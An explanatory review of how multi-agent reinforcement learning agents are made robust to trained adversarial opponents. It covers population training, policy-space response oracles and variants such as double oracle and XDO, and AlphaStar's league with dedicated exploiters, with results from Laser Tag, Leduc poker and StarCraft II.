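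In Laser Tag, the average adversary overtook its self-play victim in fewer than 15 million timesteps, less than 60% of the number used to train the victim. But some victims were easy to beat and others were very robust, although they differed only in their random seeds.

In Simple Push, the attack's success depended on which role the adversary played. As the defender, it earned almost twice as much reward after 25 million timesteps as the ordinary self-play defender. As the aggressor, it took about 20 million timesteps to match the ordinary self-play aggressor and was only slightly ahead after 50 million. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the defender has the advantage because it knows the target and can mislead an aggressor that is watching it for clues. They therefore concentrated on protecting the aggressor.

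### Attacks on the population-trained agents

In Laser Tag, Czempin and Gleave trained protagonists against 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Larger populations generally delayed the first successful attack, though the results were noisy and the relative gains shrank as the population grew. With 80 opponents, they report that an adversary had to train for "almost double the timesteps as the selfplay victim". The attack took almost 50 million timesteps if this refers to the victim's own 25 million timesteps, or under 30 million if it refers to the timesteps needed to attack a self-play victim.

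The population-trained agents also varied less than the self-play agents. This is useful to a developer who can train only one agent, because self-play might produce either a robust agent or a weak one.

Adversaries that trained for longer eventually beat the population-trained agents, whereas attacks on the self-play agents became unstable and, on average, less effective after about 20 million timesteps. Czempin and Gleave conclude that self-play is more robust than population training against attackers who train for longer.

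This conclusion overrates self-play. An attacker can save copies of the adversary during training and use the best one. If an adversary beats the victim after 15 million timesteps, the victim is exploitable, even if further training makes that adversary worse. The instability may be due more to PPO than to the victims. However, the eventual success of the attacks on the population-trained agents does count against the defence, because the population only delayed them.

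For Simple Push, Czempin and Gleave used populations of 2, 4, 8 and 16. They counted an attack as successful if the adversary scored higher than the protagonist's training opponents averaged at the end of training, because the roles are unequal and a score of zero does not indicate an even contest. After 25 million timesteps, adversaries scored about as much against the population-trained aggressors as an ordinary defender scored against a self-play aggressor. With up to 50 million timesteps, they scored slightly higher than the training opponents.

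In Simple Push, training against two opponents protected the aggressor as well as training against 16 did. Czempin and Gleave attribute this to the game having few high-level strategies, whereas Laser Tag allows many variations. They add that a little variety in training may be enough to overcome the effect of the message channel. The second explanation is plausible because two opponents that send different meaningless messages already give the aggressor a reason to ignore the messages.

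### What the defence costs

A defender who uses $n$ opponents has to train $n+1$ agents. The table shows how much training attack and defence therefore require. The totals and percentages are calculated from Czempin and Gleave's figures, and the second row uses the higher reading of the Laser Tag result.

| Victim | Training the defence (million timesteps) | First successful attack (million timesteps) | Attack as a share of defence |
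|---|---|---|---|
| Laser Tag, self-play | 25 | under 15 | under 60% |
| Laser Tag, 80 opponents | 81 × 25 = 2,025 | almost 50 | about 2.5% |
| Simple Push, 2 opponents | 3 × 25 = 75 | at least 25 | at least 33% |
| Simple Push, 16 opponents | 17 × 25 = 425 | at least 25 | at least 6% |

In Laser Tag, the defence used 81 times as much training as self-play, and the attack then needed a little over three times as much training to succeed. On the lower estimate, the attack needed only twice as much, which was less than 1.5% of the training used for the defence. Tseng and colleagues often measure robustness as the attacker's training as a share of the victim's, and by that measure the population made the agent less robust. The agent would still be harder to beat for an attacker with a fixed amount of training. In Simple Push, the extra 14 opponents added 350 million timesteps of training for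 no measurable benefit.

Czempin and Gleave believe that defenders can often tolerate the extra cost. They argue that:

- A defender can limit how long an attacker trains, for instance by offering access to the agent only through an interface that restricts the number of queries.
- Some games need few opponents, as Simple Push did.
- Defenders often have considerable computing power. A population is unlikely to stop a nation state but may stop attackers with few resources.
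- Opponents can train in parallel, so the defence need not take 81 times as long.
- Once self-play has converged, further self-play is usually of little use, whereas a population gives the defender a way to turn additional computation into robustness.

The argument about query limits is the strongest, but it applies only if the agent stays on the defender's servers. Anyone can download KataGo, for example, and query it without restriction. The limit would also have to be in the right range for population training to help much. In Laser Tag, a limit of 20 million timesteps would stop the average attack on the agent trained against 80 opponents but not the average attack on a self-play agent. A limit of 5 million might protect both, so training against a population would add little.

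A defender could instead use the same 2,025 million timesteps to train 27 self-play agents for 25 million timesteps each, attack each one for 50 million, and keep the agent that resisted best. Some of the self-play victims in Laser Tag were already very robust, so this simpler method might be competitive with training against a population of 80. The defender would still need to test the chosen agent against a newly trained adversary, because it might have survived the first attack by luck.

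### Adversary populations in robot control

In robot control, adding adversaries stopped helping much sooner. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) wanted simulated robots to cope with physical conditions different from those in training. Their adversary adds a disturbance to the robot's own actions rather than controlling a second robot. The disturbance can be up to a quarter of the largest action the robot can take, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's.

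They illustrate the problem with a robot that walks east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push north against it, and may become unstable when the wind stops. With several adversaries, a robot that learns to cancel one wind becomes vulnerable to another, so it eventually has to learn to walk carefully in any wind.

The robot, with network weights $\theta$, plays each training run against one of $n$ adversaries, with weights $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$. The training objective is

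$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G(\theta,\phi_i),$$

where $G(\theta,\phi_i)$ is the robot's expected total discounted reward when adversary $i$ supplies the disturbance. The factor $1/n$ appears because every adversary is equally likely to play. The robot therefore maximises its average result, and could accept a heavy loss to one adversary in return for small gains against the others. This becomes easier as $n$ grows, because each adversary contributes less to the average.

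Vinitsky and colleagues then tested robots against adversaries from other training runs. A robot trained with one adversary did well against that adversary and very badly against the others. Robots trained with three did well against all of them. But the unfamiliar adversaries had learned to disturb other robots, so this is a weaker test than training a new adversary against the finished robot. Vinitsky and colleagues also considered whether the adversaries in the groups of three were simply weaker, but they thought the improvement was real because the same robots did better when friction changed.

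The next table gives each robot's average reward in eight unfamiliar test conditions, by the number of adversaries in training.

| Robot | None | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Experiments on Hopper, a one-legged robot, used up to 11 adversaries, at which point the machines ran out of memory. Hopper's performance improved as the number of adversaries rose to three and generally declined after that.

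Vinitsky and colleagues think the decline occurred because they kept total training constant. With three adversaries, each one plays about a third of the training runs, and with 11 it plays about an eleventh. Each adversary then learns less, and the robot learns to exploit poorly trained opponents. They note that they have not proved this explanation. *DiffFP* (2025) describes the same problem in methods that build a population from approximate best responses. On a limited budget, each response has to stop training early, so the population fills with under-trained policies.

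Czempin and Gleave avoided this problem by giving every opponent as much training as the protagonist, which is why the total amount of training rose with $n$. This difference may explain why larger populations continued to help in Laser Tag, but it can't explain why the relative gains still shrank, or why they stopped at two opponents in Simple Push. New random seeds may have produced opponents much like those already in the population. The experiments also differed in that Vinitsky and colleagues measured rewards under changed physical conditions, while Czempin and Gleave measured how long it took to train a successful attacker.

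### How many opponents a game requires

Czempin and Gleave do not determine how much larger the population must be for more complex games. If the required size grew in proportion to the number of possible states, the method would be infeasible for large games, because each opponent would also take longer to train. They expect it to depend more on the number of high-level strategies, which can be large in games with very simple rules and small in visually complex video games.

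Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, offer some theoretical support for this view. They divide a game's strategies into layers, so that every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within a layer. They consider a version of fictitious play that keeps a fixed-size population and repeatedly replaces one member with a new strategy that beats all the current members. They prove that this process converges if the population is at least as large as the lowest layer that any of its members occupies, regardless of how many states the game has. In rock-paper-scissors, the three moves form a single layer, so a population of three is enough.

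But the layers can be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues show that if each player can pass $n$ bits of information to the other through its moves before the game is decided, the game contains a cycle of about $2^n$ strategies. For tic-tac-toe, $n$ is 5.58, which gives 47 strategies. For Go, $n$ is at least 1,000. One token from the 50-token channel in Simple Push carries about 5.6 bits, roughly as much as a whole game of tic-tac-toe, yet two opponents were enough in that game. The strategies in these long cycles are mostly strange and weak, and agents may never encounter them in training.

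Czarnecki and colleagues expect the layers to become small near the top, where strong players are. But amateurs, KataGo and its adversary form a cycle, so by definition all three belong to the same layer. A population large enough to satisfy the theorem might then have to cover everything from amateur to superhuman play.

Czempin and Gleave ask whether a smaller population could work as well if its members were made as different as possible. Using different random seeds provides only the variety that happens to emerge in training. Other methods choose opponents more deliberately, either by adding a best response to the strategies found so far or by giving opponents different roles.

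## Policy-space response oracles in games small enough to solve

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) builds a pool of policies one at a time, training each new policy to beat a mixture of the earlier ones. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for games in general, but researchers have tested it mainly in games small enough for a computer to calculate exact best responses. An exact best response is the strongest possible attack, so researchers can test a policy in these games without training a new adversary that might miss a stronger attack.

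### How PSRO builds its pool

Each player starts with a pool containing a single policy that acts at random. PSRO then repeats four steps:

1. Every policy in one player's pool plays every policy in the other's, and the average scores fill a payoff table.
2. A solver treats the table as a small game in which a player's only decision is which policy to use. It computes a mixture for each player, meaning a probability for every policy in the pool.
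3. Each player trains a new policy by reinforcement learning against the other player's mixture, which stays fixed. A policy drawn from the mixture plays each training game.
4. The new policies join the pools, and the loop returns to the first step to fill in the missing scores.

The finished agent is the last mixture. It draws one policy before each game and follows it to the end.

The third step is effectively an adversarial attack, since a learner trains against a frozen opponent solely to beat it. PSRO runs this attack on its own agent in every round and adds the attacker to its population. Gleave and colleagues, by contrast, retrained their runner against one adversary and did not repeat the process.

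The solver in the second step determines which method results. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives a loop much like naive self-play, and equal weights give fictitious play. A Nash equilibrium of the payoff table gives the double oracle method, which Brendan McMahan and others published in 2003. Lanctot and colleagues preferred solvers that give every policy at least a small probability because, they argued, a response trained against an exact equilibrium learns nothing about situations the equilibrium never reaches.

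### Why double oracle must end at an equilibrium

Double oracle assumes that equilibria and best responses are computed exactly. A pure strategy specifies one action for every situation a player could face. A finite game has finitely many pure strategies, and a player always has a pure best response.

If neither player's best response scores more than the current mixture, neither can gain by deviating, and the mixtures are an equilibrium of the whole game. Otherwise, some best response scores more, and it must be new because no strategy already in the pool scores more than the mixture. Every round that fails to reach an equilibrium therefore adds at least one new pure strategy. The game has finitely many pure strategies, so the process eventually reaches an equilibrium.

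Rock-paper-scissors shows how little this guarantees before double oracle finishes. The table follows the algorithm from a pool containing only rock, with a win scoring 1 and a loss −1.

| Pool | Equilibrium within the pool | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 each | None gains | 0 |

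Paper beats rock, so a player restricted to those two moves always plays paper and loses every game to scissors. Adding the second strategy has made the player no less exploitable. Exploitability falls only when the pool contains every strategy in the equilibrium. Naive self-play goes through the same three moves but discards each one as it learns the next, so it never has all three to mix.

Exploitability can also rise before double oracle finishes. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a game with three strategies in which the second beats the first by 1 point, the third beats the second by 2, and every other pairing is a draw. Starting from the first strategy, double oracle adds the second and switches to it entirely, which doubles its exploitability. Adding the third strategy then brings exploitability to zero. In a version with nine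 strategies, exploitability rose in every round except the last. A developer who stops early may therefore have a more exploitable agent than at the start.

### PSRO in Laser Tag and Leduc poker

Lanctot and colleagues first measured how badly agents overfit to their training partners. They trained several pairs of agents in Laser Tag, changing only the random seed, and then swapped partners between pairs. In their version of the game, a tagged agent loses no points, so the two agents' combined score can vary. When agents played with a partner from another pair, that score fell by 34% on a small map and by 72% on the largest.

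In the same test, deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH), a parallel approximation of PSRO that fixes the number of policies in advance and trains them all at once, reduced the losses to 5.5% and 15%. The unfamiliar agents had trained in the same way and were not trying to exploit any particular agent, so the result concerns ordinary generalisation and provides little evidence about adversaries.

Leduc poker allows the stricter test. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player puts in one chip and receives a private card, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then turns up a shared card, and the players have a second round of betting. A player whose card matches the shared card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins.

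PSRO and DCH at first reduced exploitability faster than neural fictitious self-play, a deep-learning version of the fictitious play described by Heinrich and colleagues. Later their progress flattened, and neural fictitious self-play finished with lower exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues attribute this to where the mixing happens. PSRO picks a whole policy before the cards are dealt, while neural fictitious self-play learns separate probabilities for each decision, including those late in a hand.

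The order reversed against fixed opponents. PSRO and DCH won more than fictitious play did against a random player and against strategies computed by counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method that goes through the game tree and shifts probability towards actions that would have scored better. An agent can therefore do better against the opponents a tester chooses and still be easier to exploit.

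### Training several responses at once

PSRO is slow because each new policy must finish training before the next can start. In *Pipeline PSRO*, McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) developed a version that trains several policies at once, each at a different level. The lowest trains against the mixture of finished policies. Each higher one trains against the finished policies and the unfinished ones below it. When the lowest stops improving, the program freezes it, and the next one up, already partly trained, takes its place.

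The lowest policy always faces a fixed mixture before it freezes, so with exact best responses the procedure is equivalent to double oracle and has the same guarantee. In Leduc poker with three workers, Pipeline PSRO reached an exploitability of 0.4 chips almost twice as fast as a simpler scheme in which all workers train against the same mixture. DCH never reached low exploitability. Its lower levels keep changing after they have settled, which disturbs every level above them.

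Balduzzi and colleagues proposed another parallel method, Rectified PSRO, in which each policy trains only against those it already beats or draws with. McAleer and colleagues show that it can stop before reaching an equilibrium. Their example adds a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors that beats each of the other three by 0.4 points. Starting from rock, Rectified PSRO finds paper and then scissors, and mixes the three equally. Rock then trains against an even mix of rock and scissors, to which the best response is rock. Paper and scissors likewise produce only copies of themselves. The method therefore halts without finding the fourth move, which would gain 0.4 points a game against the equal mix. Ordinary double oracle trains against the mix of all three moves and finds the fourth immediately.

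The same team ran Pipeline PSRO on Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces that is far too large to solve. The agent won 71% of games on average against the existing programs, none of which could beat even intermediate human players. The payoff of each newly trained response also fell over time, which is encouraging but ambiguous, because it would also fall if the learner missed attacks that a better learner would find.

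### Choosing the least exploitable mixture

The rise in exploitability comes from how double oracle picks its mixture. It looks for an equilibrium among strategies in the two pools and ignores attacks from outside them. Anytime double oracle keeps the player's own choice restricted but lets the opponent use any strategy in the game. With $\Pi_i$ the player's pool, $v_i$ the player's average score and $\pi_{-i}$ the opponent's strategy, it solves

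$$\max_{\pi_i\in \mathrm{mix}(\Pi_i)}\;\min_{\pi_{-i}}\; v_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}),$$

where $\mathrm{mix}(\Pi_i)$ is the set of all mixtures of policies in the pool. Since the pool only grows, every mixture available in one round remains available in the next, and the worst-case score cannot fall.

With rock and paper in the pool, the solution is to play rock 1/3 of the time and paper 2/3. Scissors then earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 a game, paper also earns 1/3, and rock loses. Exploitability falls to 1/3, whereas it was still 1 with double oracle. But paper and scissors are equally good responses, and if the learner returns paper, which is already in the pool, the method gets stuck. McAleer and colleagues therefore require a best response that is not already in the pool whenever one exists, and acknowledge that a reinforcement learner may have trouble finding it.

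Considering every possible opponent is also too slow in a large game. The learned version, Anytime PSRO, trains one opponent continuously while shifting the mixture towards the policies that score best against it. This version has no guarantee, because the opponent may lag behind the true best response.

In Leduc poker with a table-based learner, Anytime PSRO was less exploitable than PSRO and its exploitability did not rise, though both ended far more exploitable than CFR would. With neural networks, its final exploitability was close to PSRO's, but its exploitability curve was smoother. For Goofspiel, a bidding game with 13 cards, McAleer and colleagues estimated exploitability by training new opponents from scratch against saved copies of the agents. Anytime PSRO was less exploitable by this measure. The difference was clearest in an artificial game where players choose continuous movements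 on a hilly surface. PSRO needed about five million games there to become no more exploitable than its random starting point.

### Mixing at every decision

Leduc poker exposed another flaw, which faster training or a better choice of mixture does not fix. A pure strategy specifies an action for every situation, so the number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the number of situations. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *XDO* with two tables of rock-paper-scissors. Player 1 chooses a table, both players see the choice, and they play one round there. Player 2 needs a move for each table and so has 3 × 3 = 9 pure strategies, but would have 59,049 with ten tables.

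If both tables use the usual scoring, player 2 could reach equilibrium by mixing only three of the nine plans: rock at both tables, paper at both, or scissors at both. But PSRO with exact best responses added all nine in 122 of 150 trials. A best response exploits imbalances in the opponent's current mixture at each table, so it need not be one of those three plans.

Extensive-form double oracle (XDO) allows any action that some policy in the pool would take in a given situation, then solves the game restricted to those actions. A player can therefore combine one policy's move in one situation with another policy's move in a different situation. Every round but the last adds at least one action, so the number of rounds is at most the number of situations. In Leduc poker, XDO needed about a tenth as many rounds as PSRO to approximate an equilibrium.

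Each round takes more computation, however. XDO solves its restricted game to within a tolerance that it repeatedly halves, and each halving roughly quadruples the work. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) calculates that the total number of samples can therefore still grow exponentially in the worst case, which the number of rounds alone does not reflect.

### Making the pool more varied

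Other researchers tried to make each new policy differ from its predecessors, as Czempin and Gleave had suggested for populations. Most of these methods, including Balduzzi and colleagues', measure variety by the scores that policies obtain against the current opponents. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* that a wider range of scores is neither necessary nor sufficient for a less exploitable pool. Two policies that play quite differently can have identical scores against the current opponents, and a policy can also earn an unusual set of scores by losing on purpose.

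They judge a pool by its population exploitability, which is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its policies can achieve. In the rock-paper-scissors run, this figure goes from 1 to 1/3 to 0. It can never increase when a policy joins the pool, even in rounds where PSRO's chosen mixture becomes worse. Their method, PSD-PSRO, trains the new policy $\pi_i$ to maximise

$$u(\pi_i,\sigma_{-i})+\lambda\min_{\pi'\in\mathrm{mix}(\Pi_i)}\mathrm{dist}(\pi_i,\pi'),$$

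where $u$ is its average score against the opponent's mixture $\sigma_{-i}$ and $\lambda$ sets how much variety counts. The second term measures how far the policy's behaviour lies from anything the pool can already imitate by mixing. A new policy gains nothing by losing deliberately unless it also behaves differently. Yao and colleagues report lower exploitability than earlier PSRO variants across several games.

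More recent variants have mostly been tested on the same small games. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove the games played to fill the payoff table, which can take a lot of computation. McAleer and colleagues' 2022 experiments used 3,000 games per pairing in Leduc poker, so two pools of 100 policies would require 30 million. The simulation-free method was slightly less exploitable than PSD-PSRO in Leduc and took less time, but it also borrowed PSD-PSRO's variety term.

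*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reports the lowest final exploitability among the variants it compares. Its test games include Kuhn poker, a very simple form of poker with one private card per player. The paper attributes the result to how the method chooses its final mixture of policies. That mixture's exploitability comes close to the pool's population exploitability, which is the lowest that any mixture of the pool's policies can reach. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from better policies.

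*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) replaces the learner with a language model that writes each best response as a computer program. The best version scored 4.4 on a measure of exploitability in repeated Leduc poker, but the measure included only three opponents: one that always calls, one that always folds and one computed by a variant of CFR. Such a test can miss the strongest attack, and a full best response might gain much more.

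These comparisons also pit PSRO variants mainly against one another, whereas Rudolph and colleagues found that well-tuned policy-gradient methods could match or beat PSRO.

### Continuous control

The proof for double oracle relies on a finite number of pure strategies, but a player who steers a car can choose among infinitely many angles. *DiffFP* addresses such games with fictitious play instead of PSRO, and focuses on improving the best response.

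Many learners for continuous control choose actions from a bell curve centred on one value. If a driver could overtake well on the left or the right but not in the middle, a policy with a single bell curve has to favour one side, and an opponent can learn to block it. DiffFP instead uses a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and removes the noise in small steps, guided by what the agent observes, to produce an action. Different starting numbers can lead to different good actions, so the policy can overtake on either side. A second network estimates how good each action is, and training shifts stored actions slightly to raise their estimates before the policy learns to reproduce them. Fictitious play also requires an average strategy, which the program forms by drawing from its stored past best responses.

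In a racing game, DiffFP's attacker closed the gap or overtook in 12 of 20 trials, compared with 3 for an agent built on another diffusion method. With up to five unfamiliar opponents on the track, DiffFP's agent crashed in 4 of 20 trials and the other agent crashed in 11. In a pursuit game where agents try to mislead an adversary about their target, DiffFP's agents won 75 to 79 of 100 games against adversaries trained with other methods.

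None of those opponents had trained against the finished agent. An adversary trained with Czempin and Gleave's population method did 90% better against DiffFP's agents than the same learner without a population, so the agents' resistance depended on the attacker.

The exploitability figures are also hard to trust. In the racing game, two of the standard learners appeared to converge to low exploitability, but one produced cars that drove in circles and the other produced cars that left the track. A competent opponent should beat cars that make no progress, so the low figures suggest that the learner used to estimate the best response was too weak to beat them.

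### How many rounds a game can require

Double oracle's guarantee puts no useful limit on its running time. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves this with a game in which two players each secretly choose a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. The player with the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one, and equal numbers are a draw. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose $n-1$.

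If the largest number in the pools is 6, the equilibrium within the pools is for both players to choose 6. The best response is 7, which wins 2 points, while any higher number wins only 1. The next round adds 8, and so on. Exploitability stays at 2 until the players reach the highest number. If the players choose their numbers one binary digit at a time, $k$ digits give $2^k$ numbers, but describing the game takes only about $k$ states. With 20 digits there are 1,048,576 numbers. If the two starting numbers are random, there is a one-in-four chance that both are in the lower half, and double oracle then needs more than 500,000 rounds to find a strategy that never loses.

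A game may also require many rounds because its equilibrium uses many strategies. In another of Zhang and Sandholm's examples, one player writes down a string of $k$ digits and the other tries to guess it. An exact equilibrium needs exponentially many strings, but a mixture of $t$ strings is within about $1/t$ of equilibrium. A developer could therefore reasonably stop early, unlike in the number game, where doing so leaves the agent as exploitable as before.

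These are worst cases. For games whose positions form a tree, such as poker, the zero-sum proof assumes that double oracle starts badly and that every tie between equilibria or best responses breaks in the least helpful way. The proof fails if the method accepts only responses that improve the score by some minimum amount. It is an open question whether tree-shaped games can force exponentially many rounds without the bad start and unhelpful tie-breaking. Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice, tens or hundreds of rounds have been enough for strong play even in very large games.

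An agent can play well and still be exploitable, and relying on a learned best response makes this harder to detect. PSRO can stop because its learner failed to find an improvement, whereas exact double oracle stops only when none exists. *Pipeline PSRO* proves that in symmetric games, if the pool lacks some strategies that an equilibrium uses, at least one of the missing strategies does not lose to the current mixture. A learner that only avoids losing might therefore find a useful addition, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

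Czarnecki and colleagues liken real games to a spinning top because they expect cycles to shrink at high skill. If they are right, a pool that has reached a high level should need few further strategies. KataGo's defeat counts against this hypothesis. PSRO can search for opponents like the one that beat KataGo whether or not the hypothesis holds, because it trains each new policy only to beat the current mixture, even if that policy loses to other opponents.

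The obstacle is the amount of computation required. If each response took about 10% of KataGo's training computation, as Wang and colleagues' adversary did, a hundred rounds of PSRO would take ten times as much computation as training KataGo, not counting the games played to fill the payoff table.

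## Leagues with dedicated exploiters in StarCraft II and fighting games

Basic PSRO trains best responses one after another, whereas league training runs attackers and defenders side by side. A league is a growing pool of agents, some still learning and others frozen. Some of the learners, called exploiters, train only to find weaknesses in other members. DeepMind developed the method for AlphaStar, its program for the strategy video game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, report that AlphaStar reached the highest rank of human players. They did not train a new adversary against the finished program, but another group later ran that test on a much smaller league in a fighting game.

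### AlphaStar's three kinds of agent

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each sees only what is near their own units. A player controls one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), whose different units call for different strategies. Many strategies beat some opponents and lose to others, so naive self-play can cycle through the same strategies without improving overall.

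Useful strategies are also hard to discover by trial and error. An agent that has learned to fight on the ground will play worse if it starts building aircraft it cannot yet use. Every agent in the league therefore starts as a copy of a network trained on 971,000 recorded games to imitate human players. Reinforcement learning then improves each agent, with a penalty for departing from the imitation network.

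The league had twelve learners of three types, which differed in whom they played and how often they started again from the imitation network.

| Type | Number | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Reset to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all frozen players, 15% past main exploiters and players it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
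| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or older copies of them | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time a copy joins |
| League exploiter | 6 | All frozen players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance each time a copy joins |

The league had one main agent for each race, and these three were the finished product. If a main agent had no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters to practise against, it spent that 15% of its games on self-play instead. A main exploiter that won less than 20% of its games could practise on older copies of the main agents, since it would learn little from losing constantly. League exploiters looked for strategies that no member of the league could beat.

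The exploiters did not have to be good all-round players. Resetting them encouraged them to find a different weakness each time. In Czempin and Gleave's populations, by contrast, the opponents differed only in their random seeds.

Each learner used 32 of Google's specialised processors for 44 days, and the league accumulated almost 900 frozen players. Nine of the twelve learners were exploiters, so three-quarters of this hardware trained agents used only to improve the others. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that using three types of agent substantially increases the computation needed for training.

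### Favouring opponents the agent still loses to

Fictitious play gives every past opponent equal weight, which wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats. AlphaStar used prioritised fictitious self-play, which chooses frozen opponents according to the agent's record against them. Agent $A$ meets opponent $B$, from a set of candidates $\mathcal{C}$, with probability

$$\frac{f(\mathbb{P}[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C\in\mathcal{C}} f(\mathbb{P}[A \text{ beats } C])}.$$

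The standard weighting is $f_{\text{hard}}(x)=(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the agent's win rate against an opponent and $p$ is a positive number. An opponent that the agent always beats gets zero weight, and a larger $p$ shifts more games to the hardest opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents instead used $f_{\text{var}}(x)=x(1-x)$, which favours opponents of about the agent's own strength.

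Suppose an agent beats opponent X in 90% of games, Y in 50% and Z in 20%. With $f_{\text{hard}}$ and $p=1$, their weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, which sum to 1.4. The agent therefore plays Z in 0.8/1.4, or 57%, of its games. The table shows the share of games against each opponent under different rules.

| Rule | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| $f_{\text{hard}}$, $p=1$ | 7% | 36% | 57% |
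| $f_{\text{hard}}$, $p=2$ | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| $f_{\text{var}}$ | 18% | 50% | 32% |

The weighting matters more when the league is large and exploits are rare. Suppose an agent beats 99 opponents in 95% of games but beats one exploiter in only 10%. Under equal weights, the exploiter appears in 1% of games, and learning to beat it 95% of the time would raise the agent's average win rate by less than one percentage point. Under $f_{\text{hard}}$ with $p=2$, the exploiter appears in about 77% of games, so training strongly rewards learning a defence.

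Vinyals and colleagues describe $f_{\text{hard}}$ as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result instead of the average. It therefore gives rare but serious losses more weight than the averaged objective of Vinitsky and colleagues does. But it only weights opponents already in the league, so it cannot prepare an agent for an exploit that no member has found.

### What the exploiters added

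To measure how much each component contributed, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments on one map with only the Protoss race. They measured the main agents' strength by Elo rating, which rises as an agent wins more games against rated opponents. They also calculated relative population performance, the expected result when two leagues play each other, each using its equilibrium mixture of members.

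| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter made the main agents stronger and the league as a whole harder to beat. In another set of experiments, the researchers removed the exploiters and changed only how main agents chose their opponents. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

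| Opponent selection | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play (equal weights) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritised fictitious self-play | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone produced an agent with an Elo rating almost as high as the mixture's, but it lost more than half its games against at least one earlier version of itself. Adding prioritised games against past versions largely cured this forgetting, but raised the Elo rating only slightly.

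Vinyals and colleagues treat relative population performance as a measure of exploitability, but it covers only attacks by members of the leagues being compared. The Elo ratings also come from a limited set of opponents: 17 agents trained to follow particular human strategies, and the first 20 main agents and first 20 league exploiters from the full training run. About a third of the test opponents were league exploiters, which may have favoured agents that had trained against that type.

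The full league showed two further signs of robustness. The main agents did steadily better against the 17 agents that followed human strategies and had not taken part in league training. The main exploiters also did worse over time, which Vinyals and colleagues take as evidence that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit.

Another possible explanation for the second result is that the main exploiter ran out of time. It had at most 4 billion steps before its next reset, or about 22 hours at the reported training speed of 50,000 steps a second. By the end of the run, it started from an imitation of human play and faced main agents that had trained for weeks. An attacker using one of the league's twelve training set-ups could train for the full 44 days with about 8% of the league's total compute, a smaller share than Wang and colleagues used to beat KataGo.

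*TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes another StarCraft II league, also observes that AlphaStar's main exploiters could rarely catch up with its main agents, and suggests that the computation should have been used elsewhere. Its own league had one main agent and eight exploiters, and continual training kept the exploiters competitive with the main agent throughout a 57-day run. This suggests that exploiters become less successful partly because of how they are trained, though it does not prove that AlphaStar had similar weaknesses, since TStarBot-X is a different program.

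Results within AlphaStar's league also show why a ranking of main agents can be misleading. Among the Protoss agents, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 200 rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved only main agents, with each agent winning at least 70% of games against the next, and about three million that involved at least one exploiter. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, as the spinning-top picture of Czarnecki and colleagues would predict. Nearly all the cycles involved exploiters, which, like adversaries, are trained to beat particular opponents.

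### AlphaStar against human players

Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking system. The finished agents played 90 games, 30 with each race, and won 61. Their ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, which placed them at Grandmaster level and above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The network trained only by imitation rated above 84% of players.

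AlphaStar played the games under human-like limits on its view of the map and its rate of action. It played anonymously against opponents chosen by the matchmaking system. When its anonymity was compromised after 50 games of a midpoint test, the researchers stopped the test even though the ratings were still rising. For the final test, they spread the games over several accounts to make AlphaStar harder to identify.

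These precautions gave a fair estimate of ordinary playing strength, but they prevented players from studying AlphaStar and returning with a plan to beat it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

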